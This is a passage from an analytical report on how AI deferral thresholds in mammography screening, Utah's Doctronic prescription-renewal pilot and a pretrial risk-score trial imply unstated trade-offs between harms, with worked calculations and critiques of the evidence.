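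The published figures imply a value weight between about 290 and 950. Some women might accept a weight in that range, but nobody asked them. A legal cap on damages would also lower the weight without making a missed cancer any less bad for the patient. Ahsen and colleagues point out that liability rules could shift work between people and machines.

### CoDoC: learning when to defer from past readings

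CoDoC, an earlier system built at Google and DeepMind, learned its deferral rule from clinicians' past decisions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, smooths the estimates, and defers to clinicians at the scores where they did better. It needs only scores from the AI, so a hospital can add it to a vendor's software without changing the software.

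A number between 0 and 1 sets how CoDoC trades sensitivity against specificity. As in the depression screening study, if the two counted equally, prevalence would determine the value weight, which would be about 61 in the British test data. To set the AI's own cut-off, the researchers averaged the point that matched the clinicians' sensitivity and the point that matched their specificity. This copies the clinicians' existing trade-off, which is a reasonable basis for comparing accuracy but assumes that the trade-off reflected the right values.

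The main test used scans from 25,856 British women, taken between 2012 and 2015, with 39 months of follow-up. When CoDoC deferred to double reading, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The abstract gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, but those specificities imply about 20%. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms.

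The study tested whether deferral could help at all. For five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, the researchers trained a more flexible version of CoDoC on the test data. This overstates how well it would perform on new patients, but it gives an upper limit on what any deferral rule based on the AI's score could achieve. For the two strongest systems, even this version gained almost nothing over the AI alone. An auditor could run the same check before a hospital pays for a deferral system.

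All of these results come from simulations. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies. A general objection to retrospective tests, raised in the German study below, is that nobody knows the outcome for women whom only the AI would have recalled. CoDoC's long follow-up partly answers this, because many missed cancers would have come to light within 39 months. Later researchers have adapted the approach, for example to liver scarring in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. The large prospective studies of breast screening tested other systems.

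### PRAIM: AI in the German programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The PRAIM study used software from the company Vara, which also employed some of the researchers. The software tagged low-risk scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists could still read every scan, so the AI never decided alone.

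After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it. The safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers.

The adjustment matters a great deal, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for scans the AI had tagged as normal and read the rest in their usual software. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. In the raw data, detection was only about 8% higher with AI, and recalls were 16% higher. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted by comparing scans that had the same AI tag and similar sets of readers, and several alternative methods gave similar results. That makes the finding credible, but it depends more on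 modelling than a randomised comparison would.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving every "missed cancer" the same value weight ignores this distinction, which matters because a woman might have surgery for a growth that would never have harmed her.

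Vara set the two cut-offs on earlier German data from outside the study, which is good practice. It chose them so that the AI would tag about 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. Eisemann and colleagues do not derive these target shares from a value weight or from anything women said. The AI models changed three times during the study, so an auditor would need the thresholds in force after each update.

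PRAIM's counts allow an estimate of the value weight below which AI could clear the normal-tagged scans alone. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with such scans and found 20 cancers. Leaving those scans unread would have avoided 1,885 needless recalls but missed the 20 cancers. The weighted loss would have been lower if a missed cancer is less than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. In the control group, the figures were 1,137 needless recalls and 25 cancers, so the break-even weight was 45. Counting radiologists' time strengthens the case for automation. If 100 readings count as much as one needless recall, the break-even weights rise to about 249 in the AI group and 131 in the control group.

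Eisemann and colleagues also simulated this policy. Compared with ordinary double reading, detection would have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15.0% lower, with 56.7% fewer readings.

### How deferral changes the radiologist

The two break-even weights differ partly because radiologists found fewer cancers in normal-tagged scans when using the AI viewer (0.13 per 1,000, compared with 0.23 in the control group). They may have trusted the tag and looked less carefully. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is based on 45 cancers and radiologists chose which viewer to use. A retrospective simulation could not have detected this difference. CoDoC and the cost model both reuse decisions that radiologists made without the AI, and assume that they would decide the same way under the new policy.

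There are several reasons to doubt that assumption. If the AI clears the easy scans, cancer will be more common among the rest. In PRAIM's AI group, the cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women overall, but 15.7 per 1,000 among scans without a normal tag. Radiologists who expect to find cancer more often may look harder and recall more women. They may also tire sooner if every scan is difficult, or lose their sense of what an ordinary scan looks like.

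Seeing the AI's assessment can also change a radiologist's opinion. PRAIM's safety net reduced this risk by showing nothing until the radiologist had reached a first decision. A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, hid the AI's assessment from all the ordinary readers. Only a further panel saw it, when reviewing women whom the AI would have recalled but the readers would not.

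Such changes could cancel the savings in the cost model. In the second row of the table, delegation saves about $120 per woman. If radiologists' sensitivity on the delegated scans fell from 85.6% to below about 72%, the extra missed cancers would cost more than that.

### MASAI: a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its main results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In one arm, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, the AI software Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read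 scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (Lund University, 2026).

About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, which agrees with the reported 44% fall in workload. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

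Higher detection is an incomplete measure of success because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators set out to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit of 1.18 met that standard. The interval also includes no change and a modest increase, so the trial did not establish the 12% reduction that the press often reports.

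The 20% margin is a value judgment. At the control group's rate, it would allow up to 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one in 2,800, in return for the pathway's other benefits. Unlike most deferral policies, the trial published its margin, so anyone can dispute it.

Sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The gain in sensitivity is less informative than it looks, because sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. It would have risen to about 78% even if AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000 but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some might have appeared at the next screen, where finding them early could still help, and others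 might never have caused trouble. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes the first view, noting that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help show how many were of each kind.

In the published abstract, the investigators do not explain why the second reader starts at a score of 10, or mention asking women about their values. The cut-off gives roughly the highest-scoring tenth of scans a second reader, which looks like a decision about workload. The investigators registered the trial and defined the interval-cancer analysis in the protocol, but an auditor would still have to check when they fixed the cut-off.

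The lack of a value weight matters less than usual in this trial, because almost any weight would favour the AI pathway over standard double reading. The AI pathway had no more false alarms among healthy women, probably missed no more cancers, and required much less human work. Only someone especially worried about treating harmless cancers might prefer double reading. A programme does need a weight to choose between cut-offs, for example when deciding whether scans scored 9 should also have a second reader.

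### A 2026 study in which AI reads alone

A Spanish study published in March 2026 tested the bolder policy, in which the AI clears the scans it rates low risk and no radiologist reads them. Two radiologists read the remaining scans with the AI's help. The study included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 (Allegretto, 2026, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

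Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer (2026). But the recall rate rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and the policy failed its test for keeping recalls close to the usual rate, although Allegretto's article says it passed. Each additional cancer detected came with about six additional needless recalls. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless recall would accept that exchange. If they thought it was only twice as bad, the saving in radiologists' time would have to make up the difference.

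The balance also depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI policy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 and recalled an additional 1.3% of women. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, neither rate changed much.

### What a trial at one threshold can prove

A randomised trial measures the effect of a whole pathway, including any changes in how radiologists behave. MASAI's interval-cancer result includes the effects of seeing the AI's marks, reading alone and knowing that the AI had scored the scan, which a simulation from old readings can't capture. But the trial can't separate these effects. The marks may account for the extra detection, and single reading for the time saved. If so, a programme that bought only the scoring function might save time without finding the extra cancers.

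The trial also tested only one cut-off. Researchers could estimate the effect of having two readers for scans scored 9 by running the AI on the control group's scans, which two radiologists had read, and counting the cancers among those scored 9 that only one radiologist noticed. This retrospective estimate would have the usual weaknesses, but it would show whether another trial was worth the expense.

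Results from one country may not hold in another. Recalls rose by about 15% in the Spanish study but barely changed in Germany. In Denmark, where radiologists also began using AI, recalls fell by about 20%, according to the review of over-detection. The programmes differ in their software, their routing rules and how readily they recalled women before using AI, and the studies differ in design, so it is unclear which difference matters most. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that British researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and found that the mix of scans had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

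Software updates can change the policy even if the written rule stays the same. In the comparison of Transpara versions on Norwegian scans, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers seen by only one radiologist would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%, which is probably an improvement. But the share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%, so the update would not have sent more of the cancers that screening had missed to a second reader.

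## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

An agreement in Utah would eventually let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's review, whereas in most of the breast screening studies a radiologist still read every scan. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, either recommends renewing a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed or escalates the request to a physician.

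For now, a physician checks each renewal the AI recommends before it goes to the pharmacy. The agreement would remove that check in stages, so the pilot is testing a deferral policy before it takes full effect. Utah has published the contract, the list of medicines, early results and a critical letter from its medical board, but it has not published a value weight.

### How the software handles a request

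The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the rules for these renewals and, despite its title, carries signatures from October 2025. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one or change a dose. The list of medicines it can renew has about 190 entries and excludes controlled substances and injections.

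Part 3B of the agreement's Schedule B lists three ways to involve a physician. Patients can ask for one at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal from the AI. The software must also escalate a request when the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the medicine. For example, it escalates a request if Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose.

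The agreement doesn't specify the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell why a particular request went to a physician. It does require Doctronic to log every decision point and make the log available for review.

If the software can't read the label or match the name on it, the patient gets an email address for technical support instead of a renewal or a referral to a physician. An auditor should count these patients too, since they may run out of medicine without appearing in the renewal or escalation figures.

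### Three phases without pass marks

Part 3C sets out how physicians' review shrinks as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
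| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

Two press accounts of the phases conflict with the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians check a 10% sample in phase two, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that phase one covers 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Under the agreement, clinicians review prescriptions soon after issue in phase two, and sampling begins only in phase three. A state letter of April 2026 supports the agreement's account of phase two. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, but no amendment to the phases appears to be public.

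The agreement sets no score that Doctronic must reach on any of its "benchmarks." The approval rate is a particularly poor test of readiness, because it goes up when the software becomes less careful. The state has said Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves the decision to officials' judgment.

Utah's later agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams, is stricter. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can move to the next phase only if reviewing physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops", cases that must go straight to a physician.

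Doctronic also sends the state monthly reports. They must give the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. They also cover complaints, a random sample of redacted excerpts, and any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". About three months after launch, the state had received two reports. According to the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety measures first and leave wider health and economic outcomes until later.

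### The first five months

In May, the state published a datasheet on the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size, so the table shows results per 100 requests.

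| Result | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | **72** |
| First physician agrees | 65.5 |
| First physician objects, second would renew | 4.3 |
| Neither physician would renew yet | 2.2 |
| **AI escalates** | **28** |
| Physician considers the escalation appropriate | 19.3 |
| Physician considers it overly cautious | 8.7 |

When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The datasheet reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This percentage must refer to the 72 renewals the AI recommended. It can't cover all 100 requests, because the AI recommended only 72 renewals, or only the contested renewals, because the first physician had approved none of those.

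The measured error rate therefore depends on how the pilot settles disagreements. There are 6.5 contested renewals per 100 requests if the first physician's objections count, and 2.2 if one approval out of two is enough. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% standard by the first count, with 91%, and pass by the second, with 97%.

The second review could only lower the count, because the second physicians looked only at the first physicians' objections. Suppose they would have objected to 9% of all the recommended renewals, as the first physicians did. Both physicians objected to 3%, so at least one would have objected to 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, or 10.8 renewals per 100 requests. An auditor who counted a renewal as contested if either physician objected would report five times as many contested renewals as one who required both to object.

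The headline figure of 91% also leaves out the escalations. The first physicians had reservations about roughly 26 of every 100 requests, and the AI escalated 19 of these, or about 75%. The 75% figure is more useful than the 91% for judging a system meant to decide which patients need a physician.

If the software had recommended renewal for everyone, physicians would have agreed about 74% of the time, assuming they would have renewed every prescription whose escalation they called overly cautious. They agreed with the AI's actual decisions to renew or escalate about 85% of the time. The AI therefore did better than approving everything, but by a smaller margin than one might expect from the 91% figure.

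### What agreement between physicians can show

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, since software can't always agree with physicians who disagree with each other. But when nearly every answer is "renew", reviewers will often agree by chance. Two physicians who each objected to a random 9% of renewals would agree about 84% of the time. Under the same assumption about second physicians as before, the pilot's reviewers would agree with each other about 88% of the time, only slightly more often than by chance.

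This evidence deserves limited weight for two other reasons. The reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians, and the company wants the pilot to advance, so an auditor can't assume they are fair. They also see the AI's recommendation before they decide, which may sway them as it can sway radiologists.

A deeper problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated, but the patient doesn't mention it and the Surescripts data doesn't show it, the AI and the physician can agree on the same unsafe renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a dispensing record lacks blood tests, blood pressure trends and notes from recent visits, and that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

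The memorandum nevertheless argues against requiring a full medical record for each renewal, partly because ordinary renewals often get little review either. This is fair, since covering doctors often approve refills in bulk and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber. The memorandum also argues that the list already excludes the medicines for which a record would matter most. This is less convincing, because it also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for several medicines on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

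Patient outcomes would be better evidence, as they were in the Swedish breast screening trial. Doctronic could track hospital admissions, bleeding, falls and gaps in treatment among its patients, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. At about three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit because most outcome measures belonged to later phases.

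Harm may also go unreported. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the patient's usual doctor receives no alert when Doctronic renews a prescription, although the renewal appears in Surescripts. A doctor who later treats a side effect may not know to tell the company or the state.

Doctronic's application also cited a company study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study is weak support for using the AI to renew prescriptions, because choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a long-standing medicine has become unsafe. The AI's leading diagnosis also matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

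### What 250 cases can establish

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It said the disagreements between the AI and physicians carried risks ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring about common, obvious harms but provides little evidence about rare ones.

If serious harm occurs at a true rate r, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

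r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

For 250 cases without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 1.2%. The true rate could be zero, but the data would also be compatible with about one serious harm in every 84 renewals. For 1,000 such cases, the number of patients in phase two, the bound is 0.3%.

Even a bound of 1.2% is somewhat too low. Phase one covers 250 *patients*, and if each made one request and the AI recommended 72% for renewal, it could have caused this kind of harm in only 180 renewals, which would raise the bound to about 1.65%. Doctronic says that many patients return for further prescriptions, but these repeat renewals add less information than the same number of new patients would. Follow-up also has to be long enough for harm to appear, and the full effect of a 90-day supply won't be visible in the first week.

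Phase one has another limitation, which a larger sample would not remove. Physicians can stop a doubtful renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the absence of harm is a result of the AI and the physician working together. We also can't observe what would have happened if the stopped renewals had been filled, a problem known as selective labels. Those outcomes would show whether the AI can safely work alone.

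Phase two would be the first real test of that, because physicians would review renewals only after the prescriptions had gone out. At the first five months' rates, the first reviewing physician would question about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests, or 22 if approval from either of two physicians were enough. Physicians reviewing every renewal would find all of them, though some patients might already have taken the medicine. In phase three, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals and see only about three to six of the 65.

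### Tuning the system to approve more

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines in response to the overly cautious escalations. That would change the threshold after deployment. Here the value weight w is how much worse an unsafe renewal is than a needless delay. If a new setting avoids n needless delays and adds u unsafe renewals, it lowers the weighted loss when

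w < n/u.

Suppose that, per 100 requests, the new setting approves 10 that the software used to escalate. Physicians had called eight of these escalations overly cautious and two appropriate. If renewing those two is unsafe, the change is worthwhile only if an unsafe renewal is less than four times as bad as a needless delay. Approving all 28 escalated requests would be far harder to defend. It would avoid 8.7 needless delays but add 19.3 doubtful renewals. If those were all unsafe, it would be worthwhile only if an unsafe renewal were less than half as bad as a needless delay.

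Not every doubtful renewal is harmful, since the physician may only have wanted a recent blood pressure reading. If one in 20 doubtful renewals would cause serious harm, the two in the example amount to an expected 0.1 serious harms, and the break-even weight for serious harm rises from 4 to 80. Doctronic would therefore need to estimate how severe the errors are as well as how often physicians object.

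No published document gives a value for w. In its slides, the state says that the system generally shows "overcaution, which is good", which suggests that officials consider an unsafe renewal worse than a delay. Oskowitz's remark suggests a preference for fewer escalations. These views could be consistent if the system is now more cautious than even the state would want, but nobody can determine this without a value for w.

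The state compares the two harms qualitatively in its memorandum. It cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and says that any safety analysis must count the harm that better access prevents. This is a good reason to take delay seriously, but w can't be calculated from a national total. People miss medicines for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and the total doesn't show how much harm one delayed renewal causes.

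An agreement target can also imply a weight that nobody chose. Suppose the state let Doctronic loosen the threshold as long as physicians still agreed with 91% of renewals. Of every 100 newly approved renewals, physicians could then question nine, while the other 91 would avoid a needless escalation. That rule would treat a contested renewal as about 10 times as bad as a needless escalation. A 95% target would imply a weight of 19.

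One weight for every medicine would be a poor choice anyway. A week without an allergy tablet is usually an inconvenience, while a week without a blood thinner may lead to a stroke. Renewing the blood thinner when the patient has started to bleed could be just as serious. The memorandum proposes rules that reflect such differences without putting numbers on them:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine, and related medicines from the list.
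- For three medicines that prevent clots, any sign of bleeding, a newly started interacting medicine or a planned invasive procedure should send the request to a physician.
- The AI should never renew short, tapering courses of steroids on its own.
- Chlorthalidone should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

According to the memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. By limiting what the company pays for a mistake, such a cap could lead it to choose a lower w than its patients would, as with legal costs in the mammogram model. The state proposed removing the malpractice waiver and no longer applying the cap, and its slides list changes to the liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

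Any new threshold also needs new evidence, because the 91% applies to the old one. The additional renewals would be those that were too doubtful to approve under the old threshold, so they are likely to be riskier than average. The agreement doesn't require the 250-patient review to restart after such a change. It also doesn't specify the thresholds, so it is unclear whether changing one would require the state's written approval.

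Doctronic could test a new setting by running it on logged requests and picking out those that would change from escalation to renewal. Physicians from outside the company could then judge these cases without knowing what either setting recommended. Their judgments would provide direct estimates of n and u, but a small test would miss rare harms. If the change avoided all 8.7 needless escalations per 100 requests and w were set at 100 for serious harm, the benefit would outweigh the harm only if the change added fewer than one serious harm per 1,150 requests. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,450 requests with no serious harm, far more than phases one and two are likely to provide.

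### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. The Board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires checking for side effects and new interactions, and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

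The state declined the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. It considered the pilot to be "operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician still approved every renewal. It also said it could change or cancel the pilot, and it invited the Board to review the data.

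This is a reasonable answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it relies on a safeguard that the agreement removes after phase one. The Board's clinical objection applies mainly to the later phases, and the letter doesn't specify what results would justify moving to them. The Board had the stronger case on consultation, because the parties signed the agreement more than two months before the public announcement and had time to ask the Board. Other groups later raised similar concerns. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals often need individual judgment, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards.

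The state has since formed a working group with the Board and changed parts of the pilot. The state's slides list one medicine as removed from the pilot's list, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. The Board chose a physician to oversee the reviews in Nolla's acne pilot. A second refill pilot, run by August AI, began with outside evaluators and a new formula for rating each medicine's risk, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). If the state published that formula, outsiders could check whether it weighs unsafe renewals against delays.

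The state also commissioned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, but no result appears to be public. Earlier, outside testers had tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, described every renewal as needing a physician's approval, so the pilot was still in phase one nine months after its announcement. The agreement's 12-month term ended later that month. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year, but neither an extension nor a move to phase two appears to have been announced.

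## Pretrial release: a randomised test of risk scores given to judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials receive advice from a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release people after arrest. The officials make every decision themselves, so no case is deferred to the algorithm. The county let researchers randomise which hearings received the advice. Researchers can use the resulting data to compare human decisions with and without the algorithm, and to calculate bounds on how well the algorithm could have done by itself.

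### The score and the local matrix

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) turns nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history into points. It doesn't use race or gender. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing a court date and of new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violence. The scoring is the same everywhere, according to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020).

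A local matrix converts the scores into recommended release terms. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, for example, the lowest court-date score puts a person at risk level 1 and the highest at level 5. Between those extremes, the level depends on both scores, and the violence flag raises it by one. Dane County's matrix had four possible recommendations: a "signature bond", which requires no payment before release, or cash bail of up to $500, $501 to $2,500, or more than $2,500.

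Local officials set the cut-offs. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the PSA, tells a policy team to choose a release level for each box in the grid. The team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and victim services. The guide's list doesn't mention people who have been arrested.

The team draws its first matrix before it knows how often local people with each score offend or miss court, so it can't know what value weight its cut-offs imply. If 30% of people at the cut-off for cash bail would offend after release, the cut-off implies that an offence is 2.3 times as bad as needless cash bail. If 15% would, the implied weight is 5.7. APPR asks teams to review the matrix once they have local results.

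A published matrix therefore shows where the cut-offs are, but not why they were set there. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance recommends that a matrix be a "stakeholder consensus product", but a consensus does not record how far the participants disagreed. The commissioner who heard most of Dane County's cases suspected that its matrix came from a debate about community standards held with too little time to prepare.

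### What the trial randomised

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner and both lawyers received a printout of the scores and recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The trial randomised nothing else, unlike the breast screening trial, which randomised a whole care pathway. A clerk assigned the case number when prosecutors filed charges, and the software blocked printing for odd numbers.

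The researchers measured new criminal activity, new violent criminal activity, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, and racial fairness. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a framework for evaluating such advice and applied it to 1,891 first arrests from the interim data, around 40% of the trial's cases. They called the commissioner a judge and combined the three levels of cash bail into one. They also knew the algorithm's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

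| Decision | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both choose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chooses a signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chooses cash bail, algorithm a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and algorithm both choose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Total** | **943** | **948** |

The judge's agreement with the algorithm rose from 70% to 76%, but the share of people given cash bail stayed at about 25%. The advice mainly changed which people got cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, with cash bail recommended for 36% of people.

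### Selective labels

A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended, but the court's records reveal only the first kind of error.

| Judge's decision | Person would offend on a signature bond | Person would not offend |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Error, visible | Correct, visible |
| Cash bail | Correct, hidden | Error, hidden |

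If a defendant stays in jail because he can't pay cash bail, nobody learns whether he would have offended after release. If he pays and is released, he has money at stake, so his behaviour doesn't show what he would have done on a signature bond. Nobody can therefore calculate the judge's full error rate. Counting only the observable errors would make a judge who demanded cash from almost everyone look more accurate than they were.

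### What randomising the advice identifies

Randomisation makes it possible to calculate how the advice *changes* the number of errors, even though the total stays unknown. Suppose each group has 1,000 people:

| Invented example | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 180 | 160 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 570 | 560 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 280 |

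The calculation has four steps:

1. Releases followed by an offence are visible, and the advice reduces them by 20.
2. Let N be the number of people in each group who would not offend on a signature bond. Because assignment was random, N is the same in both groups, apart from chance.
3. Needless cash bails are those N people minus the ones the judge correctly released. That gives N − 570 without the score and N − 560 with it.
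4. Subtracting one from the other removes N and leaves 10 additional needless bails. If N is 700, they rise from 130 to 140. If N is 800, they rise from 230 to 240.

Ben-Michael and colleagues write the value weight as ℓ, the harm of a needless cash bail divided by the harm of a release followed by an offence. If the second harm is w times as large as the first, ℓ is 1/w. In this example the advice changes the weighted loss by −20 + 10ℓ, so it helps when ℓ is below 2.

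The method requires the advice to affect people's behaviour only through the judge's bail decision. Otherwise N could differ between the groups and would not cancel.

### Why the algorithm alone gets a range

No group in the trial had the algorithm decide alone. But when the judge and the algorithm agree, the result is the same whoever decides, so a comparison of the two depends only on the cases where they disagree. When the judge decided without the score, there were 284 such cases.

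In 195 of these cases, the judge chose a signature bond and the algorithm would have required cash. The records include how these people behaved. If 55 offended and 140 did not, the algorithm would have avoided 55 decisions that were too lenient and made 140 that were too strict.

In the remaining 89 cases, the judge required cash and the algorithm would have given a signature bond. If none of them would have offended, the algorithm would have avoided 89 needless bails, and if all would have, it would have added 89 releases followed by an offence. The change in weighted loss therefore lies between −55 + 51ℓ and 34 + 140ℓ.

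| ℓ | Best case for the algorithm | Worst case for the algorithm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50 | +48 | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 | −30 | +104 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | −4 | +174 | Inconclusive |
| 2 | +47 | +314 | Judge alone is better |

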